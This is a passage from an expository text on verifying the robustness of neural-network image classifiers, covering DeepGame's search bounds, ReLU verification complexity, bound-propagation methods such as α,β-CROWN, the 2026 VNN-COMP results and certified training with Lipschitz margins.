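DeepGame finds its upper bounds with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a game tree by sampling. In each round, the search follows the tree built so far, mostly choosing moves that have scored well but sometimes choosing rarely tried ones. It then adds the next possible moves to the tree, plays at random from each of them until the game ends, and uses the results to update the scores of the moves that led to them.

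Every cooperative play that changes the label is a successful attack, so its distance is an upper bound on the safe radius, even without a known Lipschitz constant. If the user stops the search early, the bound may be loose but is still correct.

This reasoning does not apply to the competitive game. In the two-input network, Player I might pick x1 in a random play that ends at distance 0.8, even though the competitive value is larger than any search radius. An upper bound on feature robustness requires Player II to have a good reply to every feature that Player I could choose. Monte Carlo tree search approaches such a strategy only as its samples cover those choices.

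A lower bound has to account for the plays that the search has not tried. For the cooperative game, Wu and colleagues use A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm. It keeps a list of positions that it has reached but not yet explored further, and always continues from the one with the lowest estimated final distance. The estimate is the distance so far plus a guess at how much the distance will still grow. The guess is called admissible if it is never too high. Every play that leads to a new adversarial grid image must pass through a listed position, so if the guesses are admissible, no such image can be closer than the lowest estimate on the list.

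Under the L2 distance, adding up the lengths of the remaining moves does not give a safe guess, because the sum would overestimate the final distance. For example, two changes of 0.1 to different pixels put the image 0.14 from the original, not 0.2. A guess of zero is always safe, and with it A* examines grid images in order of their distance from the original.

In the two-input network, once A* has examined the 49 grid points out to distance 0.3 and found none classified as B, the finite safe radius must be at least 0.4. Subtracting half a grid width gives a certificate of 0.35. After 225 points, the certificate reaches 0.75. Monte Carlo tree search could find the upper bound of 0.8 in one lucky play of eight moves.

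For lower bounds on feature robustness, Wu and colleagues use alpha-beta pruning, a method used in chess programs. Suppose the search has checked all of Player II's replies to one feature and none succeeds within distance 0.8. Player I can choose that feature, so the competitive value is at least 0.8. If the search then finds a reply to a second feature that succeeds at distance 0.5, Player I has no reason to choose the second feature, and the search can skip the remaining replies to it.

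### The cost of 784 pixels

MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has images of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 values. Half the L2 grid width is then 14τ, so at τ = 0.1 the error bound is 1.4, nearly three times the standard L2 radius of 0.5. The margin condition then requires a margin of at least 1.4 times the sum of the two Lipschitz constants. Since a margin between probabilities cannot exceed 1, that sum would have to be below about 0.71.

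A* would also need far too many steps. At τ = 0.1, up to 1,568 grid images differ from the original in one pixel by one step, and about 1.23 million differ in two pixels by one step each. After A* has examined all of these, the closest remaining grid images differ in three pixels and are 0.17 from the original, so the lower bound on the finite safe radius is only 0.17. Subtracting 1.4 from this leaves no guarantee. To certify anything, A* would have to examine every grid image within 1.4 of the original.

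Under the L∞ distance, the error bound stays at 0.05 however many pixels there are, but the number of grid images is the obstacle. Each pixel can go up, go down or stay the same, so there can be 3^784 grid images within one step of the original, a number with 375 digits. If the Lipschitz constant doubles and τ has to halve, the number of grid points in a ball of fixed radius grows by a factor of roughly 2^784. Wu describes the number of grid points as proportional to the Lipschitz constant, which is true only along one axis.

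Wu and colleagues estimate that the full game tree has about 1000^20 positions for small images such as those in MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 50000^100, or roughly 10^470, for the larger photographs in ImageNet. Solving the game takes time polynomial in the size of the tree, but searching a tree this large in full is impractical, so users normally stop the search early.

### How close the bounds came

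On one MNIST image, Wu and colleagues obtained an upper bound of 2.84, more than 200 times the lower bound of 0.012. A distance of 0.012 lets a single pixel change by about three of its 255 brightness steps. A* bounds the finite safe radius, which covers only grid points, so a guarantee that also covers the images between them has to subtract half a grid width from the lower bound. Under the L2 distance, this leaves a positive radius only if the grid is very fine, with τ below 0.00086, about a fifth of one brightness step.

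They also played both the cooperative and competitive games on traffic signs from GTSRB, and the competitive game on a CIFAR-10 photograph of a ship. In each case the lower bound rose and the upper bound fell as the searches ran. Huang's *Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* reports 571,723 parameters for the traffic-sign network and lists an ImageNet network with 138 million among the experiments. The search can handle a network that large, which exact solvers cannot, because it only has to run the network, but this does not make the lower bound easier to raise.

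DeepGame did much better as an attack. Huang also reports the comparison of averages below. It uses the L0 or Hamming distance, which counts how many values or pixels have changed, regardless of how much each one changed.

| Tool | Changes, MNIST | Seconds, MNIST | Changes, CIFAR-10 | Seconds, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGame | 6.11 | 4.06 | 2.86 | 5.12 |
| C&W | 7.07 | 17.06 | 3.52 | 15.61 |
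| L0-TRE | 10.85 | 0.17 | 2.62 | 0.25 |
| DLV | 13.02 | 180.79 | 3.52 | 157.72 |
| SafeCV | 27.96 | 12.37 | 9.19 | 26.31 |
| JSMA | 33.86 | 3.16 | 19.61 | 0.79 |

C&W is an attack by Carlini and Wagner that solves an optimization problem, and JSMA uses the network's derivatives to pick pixels. The other tools come from overlapping groups of researchers around Oxford and Liverpool. DeepGame needed the fewest changes on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, L0-TRE needed the fewest, slightly fewer than DeepGame, and was about twenty times faster.

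These results do not test DeepGame's certificates, because its guarantee does not extend to the Hamming distance, as Wu acknowledges. An image that lies between grid images can differ from the nearest one in all 784 pixels, however small τ is, so the covering argument fails. In this comparison DeepGame is an attack like the others, and its numbers are upper bounds on the safe radius.

### What "grey-box" and "black-box" refer to

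DeepGame can divide an image into features in two ways. The one that Wu and colleagues call black-box uses SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), an older image-processing method that involves no neural network. SIFT blurs the image to several degrees, looks for spots that are darker or lighter than their surroundings, and records each one as a keypoint with a position, a size and a strength. DeepGame derives the blocks of pixels from these keypoints, so the blocks depend only on the image.

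The grey-box method uses a saliency map, which ranks pixels by how strongly changing them affects the network's output. Wu takes this map from a sensitivity analysis of the network, so two networks can produce different blocks for the same picture. If the analysis measures sensitivity by changing pixels and reading scores, it needs only black-box access with scores.

In the cooperative game, the choice of blocks affects only the speed of the search. The blocks together contain every pixel, so the players can reach the same grid images however the pixels are divided, and Huang notes that a uniform partition would work. In the competitive game, splitting or merging blocks changes what Player I can choose, and so can change the feature robustness.

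The labels "grey-box" and "black-box" describe how DeepGame chooses features, not what a certificate requires. Monte Carlo tree search can run on query access alone, but the lower bound on the true safe radius also needs a Lipschitz constant. Some of the tools that Wu and colleagues suggest compute this constant from the network's weights. A verifier that uses such a tool has white-box access, even if it picks its features with SIFT.

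The two-input network shows why the Lipschitz constant is necessary. Suppose another network gives the same scores at every grid point but labels a small disc around (0.95, 0.05) as B. The grid search would return a finite safe radius of 0.8 for both networks, although the second has an adversarial example less than 0.06 from (1, 0). A Lipschitz constant of 2 rules out the second network, because its margin would have to drop near the disc faster than the constant allows.

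Wu explains that tight Lipschitz constants are difficult to estimate. The method therefore assumes that a constant exists and uses a chosen τ. Every network built from the usual kinds of layer has such a constant, but the chosen τ may not be small enough for it. Unless someone checks the condition at the grid images with a valid constant, the lower bound depends on an assumption about the network.

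### The precursor of 2017

Kwiatkowska's *Safety Verification for Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* traces this line of work back to a 2017 verifier, listed as DLV in the table above, that divided the neighbourhood of an input into discrete points and searched them exhaustively, layer by layer. *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017) then introduced the game, with a tool called SafeCV.

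In Wicker and colleagues' version of the game, Player I always tries to find a close adversarial example, while Player II can cooperate, compete or act as "nature", which picks pixels at random. This random choice follows a probability distribution with a peak at each SIFT keypoint. The keypoint's size sets the peak's width, and its strength sets the peak's weight. They used only Monte Carlo tree search, so their experiments produced upper bounds and no certificates.

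The searches found attacks quickly. Wicker and colleagues tested the network that won a public challenge to recognize traffic lights in dashboard photographs. The network was more than 90% accurate, but changing an average of 4.85 of the 37,632 input values altered its answer, and the search took about 0.3 seconds per image. The researchers then tried to change the network's answer to green on the 500 images it had not labelled green. They succeeded on every one, with an average of 3.23 changes. They wrote that they had not yet found a safe network.

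Their paper also contains a safety theorem, but it has two faults. In the proof, Wicker and colleagues assume that L1 balls of radius τ/2 around the grid images cover the search region. In two dimensions, the centre of a grid cell is at L1 distance τ from each corner, twice the assumed radius, and with 784 pixels the distance is 392τ. Wu and colleagues avoid this mistake by using a radius of ½d(1, τ), which equals the distance from the centre of a cell to its corners.

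The other fault is in the upper limit on τ, which Wicker and colleagues set using the smallest change in confidence between any two inputs with different labels. In a network with continuous scores, two such inputs can lie arbitrarily close together on either side of the decision boundary, so the smallest change is zero and no positive τ qualifies. They suggest estimating this change from training and test images, but those images may not include a pair that close to the boundary. The later condition instead uses the margin at each grid image, which can be positive throughout a safe ball.

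### Videos, pixel counts, point clouds and text

*Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (Wu and Kwiatkowska, 2019) extends the game to networks that label video clips. It measures changes in optical flow, the apparent motion of each pixel between two consecutive frames. Player I picks one of the flows in the clip, and Player II alters a value in it by τ. A* still provides the lower bound, but a gradient-based search replaces Monte Carlo tree search for the upper bound.

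For a clip of a hammer throw, the gradient search reached an upper bound of 5670.31 after 20 iterations, with an altered clip that the network labelled "front crawl" with 99.86% confidence. A* raised the lower bound to 52.95 after 1,000 iterations, so the upper bound was again more than 100 times the lower bound. Both bounds are L2 distances between optical flows and are not comparable with distances between pictures. Computing the gradient took about 30 minutes per frame. Each A* iteration took minutes, and as the tree grew, improving the lower bound could take hours.

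Wu and Kwiatkowska describe every change below the lower bound as safe, including changes between grid points. As with images, their error bound supports this only for changes below the lower bound minus half a grid width. They also state the Lipschitz condition for distances between videos but the error bound for distances between flows. How the two distances relate depends on the method that extracts the flow, and they do not specify that relation. The certificate of 52.95 is therefore less secure than it appears.

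The Hamming distance needed a separate tool, which Wu calls DeepTRE and the table lists as L0-TRE. It works through subsets of one, two or more pixels to produce bounds for this distance. On a network trained on shrunken MNIST digits, the upper and lower bounds met after a few iterations for most of 5,300 test images. On full-size digits, the bounds took more computation to converge, partly because the tool had many more pairs of pixels to examine.

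Researchers have since studied other kinds of input. Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2019), in *Robustness of 3D Deep Learning in an Adversarial Setting*, removed points from three-dimensional scans instead of changing pixel values. Removing 32 of 2,048 points made a network label a man in a winter coat as a plant. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (2020) returns to Monte Carlo tree search, with moves that replace words in a text. A replacement must fit the grammar and lie close to the original word in the embedding, the list of numbers that represents each word to the network.

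## What can a verifier prove when it has the weights?

DeepGame ran the network on one grid image after another and needed a Lipschitz constant to cover the images in between. A verifier that has the weights can analyse the whole perturbation set at once, because it can write every score as a formula in the input. It searches the set for the lowest margin against each rival class, so a network with 100 classes needs 99 minimisations per image.

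Any lower bound above zero on the minimum margin proves that the label cannot change, so the verifier doesn't have to find the exact minimum. Verifiers differ mainly in how much computation they use to raise that bound. The two-input network illustrates the difference at (1, 0) under the L∞ distance with ε = 0.6, where x1 lies between 0.4 and 1.6 and x2 between −0.6 and 0.6. The hand calculation gives a minimum margin of 1.5 − 2·0.6 = 0.3, so the network is robust, but some methods fail to prove it.

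### Why ReLU makes the problem hard

A network without ReLUs would be a linear function, and its minimum over a box would be easy to find: we set each input to whichever end of its range lowers the output. A ReLU complicates this because it has two modes, active when its argument is positive and inactive when it is negative. Once we fix the mode of every ReLU, the network is linear on the part of the box where those modes occur. Linear programming, a standard method for minimising a linear function under linear constraints, can quickly find the minimum on that part.

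In the two-input network, the ReLU arguments are z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2. At ε = 0.6 both range from −0.2 to 2.2, so each can be negative or positive, which gives four cases to check.

| Active ReLUs | Margin | Lowest margin in the square |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2·x1 − 0.5 | 0.3, at (0.4, 0) |
| First only | x1 + x2 − 0.5 | 0.3, at (0.4, 0.4) |
| Second only | x1 − x2 − 0.5 | 0.3, at (0.4, −0.4) |
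| Neither | −0.5 | None, because x1 would have to be 0 or less |

This proves robustness, but a network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n cases, which is hopeless for even a few hundred ReLUs.

No known algorithm avoids this growth on every network. Deciding whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example in a given box is NP-complete, and translating the 3-SAT problem into a network shows why. 3-SAT asks whether variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list, such as "a or b or not c", is true. Let each variable be a network input between 0 and 1. The term ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)) is 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true, so one minus the sum of these terms reaches 1 only if every clause is true. A second output, which is positive unless every input is exactly 0 or 1, rules out fractional inputs. An algorithm that can verify such networks can therefore solve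 3-SAT, and through it every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can do this in polynomial time.

The theorem concerns the worst case over all networks, so a particular network may still be easy to verify. Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark of 100 random 3-SAT formulas, translated into ReLU networks in this way, with up to 100 variables each. Four tools solved all 100 within the time limits, although a formula with 100 variables has 2^100 possible assignments.

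The difficulty also depends on ε, which determines how many ReLUs can change mode within the box. Researchers call a ReLU stable if it stays in one mode throughout the box and unstable otherwise. At ε = 0.1 around (1, 0), z1 and z2 both stay between 0.8 and 1.2, so both ReLUs are stable, and one linear calculation is enough to determine whether the network is robust in that box. Larger boxes make more ReLUs unstable, and each unstable ReLU doubles the number of cases.

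### Exact encodings

Early complete verifiers handed the problem to general-purpose solvers. Mixed-integer programming extends linear programming with variables that can only take whole values. Suppose a ReLU has argument z, output a, and a known range from l to u for its argument, with l negative and u positive. The encoding adds a switch d, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u·d, a ≤ z − l·(1 − d).

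With d = 1, these inequalities force a = z, and with d = 0, they force a = 0. The solver can therefore choose a mode, but the output must be one the ReLU would produce. For the two-input network at ε = 0.6, both ReLUs have l = −0.2 and u = 2.2, and minimising the margin under the eight inequalities gives exactly 0.3.

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) states the same problem in logic. The solver searches for an input in the box that makes the margin zero or negative by trying a mode for each ReLU and checking whether the resulting linear constraints have a solution. When a combination of modes is impossible, the solver adds a rule that excludes it from the rest of the search. NeuralSAT, one of the tools in the competition, still works this way, but it uses neural-network bounds to detect impossible combinations early.

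Both encodings give complete verifiers, but their running time can grow exponentially with the number of unstable ReLUs. Tight bounds l and u greatly reduce this time, because a ReLU that is provably stable needs no switch. Bound propagation aims to compute such bounds quickly.

### Interval bounds

Bound propagation takes the least computation when it carries one range per neuron through the network, layer by layer. A sum of two numbers can't be lower than the sum of their lowest values, and a ReLU turns a range from −0.2 to 2.2 into one from 0 to 2.2. For the two-input network at ε = 0.6, each ReLU output lies between 0 and 2.2, so the margin lies between 0 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 2.2 + 2.2 − 0.5 = 3.9. Because the lower bound is negative, this interval method can't prove robustness, although the true minimum margin is 0.3.

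The method loses precision because it does not track that the two ReLUs share their inputs. z1 can fall to −0.2 only when x2 is −0.6, and z2 only when x2 is +0.6, so no input produces both. Intervals record each ReLU's range but not the inputs that produced it, so they allow both values at once.

For smaller boxes, each ReLU output is at least 1 − 2ε, and the lower bound on the margin is 2(1 − 2ε) − 0.5 = 1.5 − 4ε. The bound is positive only when ε is below 0.375, so intervals certify half of the true safe radius of 0.75. In deep networks, the bounds loosen further at each layer, and intervals usually certify very little unless the network was trained for interval verification.

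### Linear relaxation and optimised slopes

CROWN, a method from 2018, bounds each unstable ReLU between two straight lines. The lower line is α·z, where the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, from 0 at l to u at u. CROWN then works backwards from the margin through the layers, substituting the lower line for each ReLU output with a positive coefficient and the upper line for each one with a negative coefficient. The result is a linear function of the inputs that is never above the true margin, and one more step finds its minimum over the box.

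For the two-input network at (1, 0), both ReLU outputs have positive coefficients, so the lower bound on m uses only their lower lines. With slope 1, each lower line is the inequality ReLU(z) ≥ z from the hand proof, which gives m ≥ 2·x1 − 0.5 ≥ 0.3, so the proof succeeds. The x2 terms cancel because CROWN keeps its bounds in terms of the inputs, while interval arithmetic does not. With slope 0, the bound becomes m ≥ 0 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, which is no better than the interval bound.

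A common rule sets the slope to 1 when a ReLU's input range extends further above zero than below it, and to 0 otherwise. The rule works here, but it sets each ReLU's slope separately and can give a poor bound for the network as a whole. α-CROWN instead adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the bound. If both ReLUs have slope α at ε = 0.6, the bound is 0.8·α − 0.5. Starting from α = 0, each step raises the bound, which turns positive once α passes 0.625 and reaches 0.3 at α = 1. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop as soon as the bound is positive, or when it runs out of time.

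### What separate relaxations cannot prove

At (1, 0) the best slopes gave the exact minimum. They can't always do so, as the same network shows at (0, 0). There its prediction is B, with a margin of

0.5 − ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2).

The two ReLU outputs sum to at most 2ε, so the true safe radius is 0.25. At ε = 0.2, the lowest margin is 0.1, so the network is robust.

This time the verifier needs upper bounds on the ReLUs, because they appear with minus signs. Both arguments range from −0.4 to 0.4, and the upper line is (z + 0.4)/2. Substituting it for both ReLUs gives

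0.5 − (z1 + z2 + 0.8)/2 = 0.1 − x1,

which falls to −0.1 at x1 = 0.2. The proof fails. Adjusting slopes cannot help, because the calculation uses no lower line and no lower straight line stays above the ReLU on this range. The error is easy to see at the point (0.2, 0), where each ReLU really outputs 0.2 but the relaxation allows 0.3.

A relaxation is convex if every point on the line segment between two allowed points is also allowed. The tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU allows every pair of argument and output in the triangle formed by the upper line and the ReLU's graph. Applied to each ReLU separately, it certifies a radius of 1/6 (about 0.167) at (0, 0). Intervals certify 0.125, and the true radius is 0.25. Neither CROWN nor its version with optimised slopes can do better than these triangles.

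To do better, a verifier has to relate several ReLUs to each other. Cutting planes do this by adding linear inequalities that involve several neurons at once, and semidefinite programming (SDP) does it with quadratic constraints between neurons. SDP usually gives tighter bounds than linear programming but needs far more computation. Verification is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time relaxation that was exact for every ReLU network would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. Unless P = NP, even these methods must fail to verify some robust inputs if they run in polynomial time.

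### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines the speed of a relaxation with the completeness of checking cases. When the bound is not positive, the verifier picks an unstable ReLU and splits the problem into two parts, one where the ReLU is active and one where it is inactive. In each part the ReLU is linear, so it needs no relaxation. The verifier computes a new bound for each part, drops the parts where the bound is positive, and splits the others again.

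At (0, 0) with ε = 0.2, we can split on the first ReLU:

- If it is inactive, it contributes 0. The margin is at least 0.5 − (z2 + 0.4)/2, which is never below 0.1, so this part is finished.
- If it is active, it equals z1. The margin is then at least 0.5 − z1 − (z2 + 0.4)/2, which can still fall to −0.1, so the verifier splits on the second ReLU as well. With both active, the margin is 0.5 − 2·x1, and with only the first active it is 0.5 − z1. Neither falls below 0.1.

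The proof needed three final cases instead of four. In a large network, the verifier can avoid far more cases, because proving one case early lets it skip every combination of the remaining ReLUs' states within that case.

A split also restricts the inputs, but simple bound propagation ignores this restriction. In the earlier example at (1, 0) with ε = 0.6, the margin is ReLU(z2) − 0.5 in the half where the first ReLU is inactive. Simple bound propagation still gives a negative bound there, because z2 can be as low as −0.2 over the whole square. But the first ReLU is inactive only where x1 + x2 ≤ 0, and there z2 is at least 2·x1, which is at least 0.8, so the margin is at least 0.3.

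β-CROWN uses this split constraint by adding a term β·z1 to the bound, with β zero or positive. Since z1 is never positive in this half, the extra term can only lower the expression, and the result is still a valid lower bound. With β = 1 and slope 1 for the second ReLU, the bound becomes

z2 + z1 − 0.5 = 2·x1 − 0.5 ≥ 0.3.

Gradient steps can adjust β together with the slopes, so the verifier does not need a slower linear-programming solver. α,β-CROWN is named after the slopes, α, and β. It processes many parts in parallel on a graphics processor and adds cutting planes. For smaller networks, it switches to mixed-integer programming, using the ranges l and u from α-CROWN.

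Some verifiers split the input box instead of the ReLUs. This works well on ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with only five inputs, and the tool PyRAT does it for small problems. For an image with 3,072 values, halving every range once would produce 2^3072 boxes, so PyRAT and most other tools split the ReLUs when the inputs are images.

### Saving work across methods and queries

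One valid proof is enough to certify an image, so a verifier can try fast methods first and use slow ones only on the images that remain. Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, tested this on an MNIST network. An SDP verifier alone took 156 minutes and certified 22% of the images. When they ran a linear-programming verifier first and gave SDP only the images it could not certify, the time fell to 72 minutes and the certified share rose to 36%. Attacks had shown that at most 48% of the images could be robust.

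The rise from 22% to 36% is surprising, because a tighter relaxation should certify everything that a looser one does. Maleki and Adibi explain that the SDP solver often failed to converge, so it missed some images that the looser method could certify. A cascade therefore protects against solver failures, and in their experiments it also cut running time by up to about 90%.

Proof sharing reuses part of one proof in another. It is useful for verifying robustness against attackers who may change any few pixels by any amount, because each choice of pixels is a separate query about the same image, and there can be hundreds or more. The verifier first proves one query, then takes the box of ranges it computed at some middle layer and widens it as far as it can while the proof still holds through the remaining layers. It stores the widened box as a template. If a later query's box at the same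 layer fits inside the template, the verifier can stop there, because it has already proved the rest.

In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) give a simple model of how much work proof reuse saves. If a fraction ρ of the queries fits a template at layer k of an L-layer network, reuse saves ρ·(L − k)/L of the work, minus the work of building and checking the templates. In a seven-layer network where 80% of queries fit, a template after the second layer would save up to 57% of the work, and one after the fifth layer up to 23%.

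Proof sharing fails when different queries make different neurons unstable. A template that covers several queries must treat every neuron that is unstable in any of them as unstable. If one query leaves ten neurons unstable and a second leaves ten others, a shared template has at least twenty. Each one loosens the bounds in later layers, so the verifier may no longer be able to prove anything about the template. Many narrow templates avoid this, but they take time to build and search. Das and colleagues found cases where templates made verification slower. Their tool, FastCert, first samples a few queries and skips templates that are unlikely to help. It was on average 1.13 times as fast as an earlier template method, a modest gain. That figure doesn't measure the speed-up over verification without templates.

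### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP tests these methods on common problems. In 2026 every tool ran on machines of equal cost, with no bonus for speed. The best tool on each benchmark scored 100 and the others received a proportional share, so the maximum over the main track's 24 benchmarks was 2,400. α,β-CROWN won with 2,344.0, followed by Vibecheck with 2,278.6, PyRAT with 1,813.6 and NeuralSAT with 1,725.5.

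α,β-CROWN had also won the year before, when NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Vibecheck is new. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It combines bound propagation, optimised slopes, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a graphics processor. A coding agent can apparently now build a verifier from known methods that nearly matches one that specialists have developed for years.

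With the 150-point penalty, one error cancels fifteen correct answers. On SoundnessBench, a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN solved 59 of 60 but made one error, which left it with 440 points. Vibecheck solved 53 without an error and won with 530. On a text-classification benchmark, NeuralSAT solved 963 of 1,080 instances but scored zero because of 86 penalties. A penalty doesn't always mean a false proof, because Ladner and colleagues also count missing counterexamples as errors.

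Five of the benchmarks test large image classifiers or networks trained for certification. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet contain small photographs in 100 and 200 classes, respectively. VGG16 is an older ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. Vision transformers cut a picture into patches and compute how strongly each patch should influence the others, which involves nonlinear functions besides ReLU. Each cell below lists the instances proved robust, falsified with a counterexample, and left undecided.

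| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 / 33 / 40 | 125 / 33 / 42 | 88 / 31 / 81 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 139 / 38 / 23 | 139 / 39 / 22 | 75 / 35 / 90 |
| VGG16 | 18 | 18 / 0 / 0 | 16 / 0 / 2 | 15 / 0 / 3 |
| Vision transformers | 200 | 123 / 0 / 77 | 111 / 0 / 89 | 70 / 0 / 130 |
| Certified training | 60 | 27 / 11 / 22 | 22 / 11 / 27 | 6 / 10 / 44 |

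The α,β-CROWN team proposed the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks and left out images that basic linear relaxation could already prove, so these counts don't estimate how many ordinary images a verifier can certify. The VGG16 results show that size alone no longer makes a network impossible to verify. But some of those instances allow only a single pixel to change, which is much easier to verify than a change to all 150,528 input values. The transformers were small, with two or three layers, and ε was only 1/255, yet α,β-CROWN couldn't solve more than a third of the instances within the 100-second limit.

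SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, runs an attack, then CROWN, then optimised slopes. It never splits, so its results show how much branch and bound contributes. On a malware-classification benchmark it proved 120 instances, one fewer than α,β-CROWN. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet it found nearly all the counterexamples but proved no instances, so splitting accounts for most of the hard proofs on those image networks.

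ACT, a tool that finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, while α,β-CROWN managed 123. This result needs caution. ACT may handle transformers unusually well, but on CIFAR-100 it proved only 35 instances, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN. The transformer benchmark can't establish whether ACT's proofs are correct, because its designers had removed nearly all images for which they could find an adversarial example. A tool that wrongly declared every instance robust could have scored just as well, and Ladner and colleagues warn that the benchmark may not reveal such errors. Even a sound method has to allow for rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic.

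### Training networks that verifiers can certify

Researchers can also make verification easier by changing the network. For example, a simpler network with the margin 2·ReLU(x1) − 0.5 has the same margin as the two-input network wherever x1 ≥ |x2|, including at (1, 0). At ε = 0.6, x1 is at least 0.4, so intervals give a lower bound of 2·0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3, which is exact, compared with −0.5 on the original network. Certified training pushes networks towards forms like this, in which simple bounds are tight.

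The basic version of the training program computes interval bounds on the margins for each training image and calculates the loss as if every margin took its lowest value, so the result is never below the true worst-case loss. In practice, intervals train better networks than tighter relaxations do. De Palma's explanation is that the loss from a tighter relaxation can jump as the weights change, which makes it hard for gradient steps to improve the network.

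Training on interval bounds alone greatly reduces accuracy on unperturbed inputs. In the simplified network above, the margin no longer depends on x2, which would be harmful if x2 carried useful information. Newer methods therefore mix two losses, one from an adversarial example and one from interval bounds. The mixture is not a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss, but this doesn't weaken the certificates, because a verifier such as α,β-CROWN produces them after training.

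AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, replaces the adversarial loss with one that trains a student network to match a teacher, an adversarially trained network of the same architecture. The student learns to give attacked images the class probabilities that the teacher gives the unaltered ones, while the interval loss keeps the student easy to verify. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the teacher was 88.67% accurate on unaltered images and 72.41% accurate under AutoAttack, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The student was 79.21% accurate on unaltered images and 68.39% accurate under attack, with a certified accuracy of 65.08%. The student is less accurate than the teacher, but its robust accuracy on the test images is known to lie between 65.08% and 68.39%.

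The table compares AD-CERT with networks that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University supplied for the competition. All results use the L∞ distance.

| Data and ε | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | AD-CERT | 99.25% | 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | AD-CERT | 98.85% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Competition, standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% |
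| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Competition, wide | 85.37% | 60.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Competition, standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.06% | 28.19% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Competition, wide | 41.89% | 28.35% |

At 2/255 the wide competition network seems less robust than the standard one, but the difference may be due to the verifier. Even with 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 14.33% of the test images for the wide network and 6.58% for the standard one. If both networks were robust on all their undecided images, the wide network would be robust on 74.61% of the test images and the standard one on 72.62%. We therefore can't tell from these results which network is more robust, and faster verification could change which training method looks best.

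At 8/255, undecided images explain much less. They made up only 1.34% of the images for the standard competition network. AD-CERT's accuracy under attack was 36.69%, less than one percentage point above its certified accuracy, so better proofs could hardly raise its certified accuracy. A network with a built-in Lipschitz bound has a somewhat higher certified accuracy of 40.39%. These accuracies are all far below the 75.28% that the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench reaches under attack at the same radius.

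## What can a verifier prove from scores, gradients or a known sensitivity bound?

A supplier that keeps a network's weights secret may still give a verifier its scores, its gradients or a Lipschitz constant. Whether this grey-box access is enough for a proof depends on how much of the perturbation set the information covers. A Lipschitz constant limits how much the scores can change between any two inputs, so it can rule out adversarial examples at inputs the verifier never tested. Gradients and activations describe the network only at the measured inputs, so without a further guarantee they support only estimates.

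### A certificate from one forward pass

Let g be the margin at an input, and suppose the verifier has a Lipschitz constant L that it trusts. Under the L2 distance, this means that moving the input by ε moves the list of scores by at most L·ε. The label can change only if the predicted class loses its whole lead over some rival. The list of scores moves least when the predicted class falls by g/2 and the rival rises by g/2, which is a Euclidean distance of √(g²/4 + g²/4) = g/√2. If L·ε is smaller than that, the lead survives. The label therefore cannot change within a radius of

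g / (√2·L).

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved this bound in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. The verifier runs the network once to read g, and L is the same for every image, so certifying an image takes about as long as classifying it. Brau and colleagues give the general formula for an Lp distance, g / (2^(1/q)·L), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The factor 2^(1/q) is √2 for L2, 2 for L∞ and 1 for L1.

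If the constant L applies to the margin itself, the factor of √2 is unnecessary and the radius is g/L. For the two-input network at (1, 0) under the L∞ distance, this gives 1.5/2 = 0.75, as in the grid search. The L2 constant of the scores is also 2, but the formula with √2 certifies a radius of only 0.53 because it allows for a rise in B's score, which never changes.

A large margin does not show that a network is robust unless the Lipschitz constant L is also known. Multiplying every score by ten multiplies both the margin and L by ten. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of a standard network, ResNet-56, for one CIFAR-10 photograph, and it drops from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. For the same photograph, a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34.

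### Why multiplying layer constants gives loose bounds

Computing the smallest valid constant exactly is NP-hard, but the product of the layers' constants is an easy upper bound. The first layer of the two-input network computes x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, and each can change by 2ε when both inputs change by ε. The last layer adds the two results, which can double the change again. The product is 4, which halves the certificate at (1, 0) to 0.375. The bound is loose because no change of size ε raises both values by 2ε, since x1 + x2 rises that much only if both inputs increase, and x1 − x2 only if x1 increases and x2 decreases.

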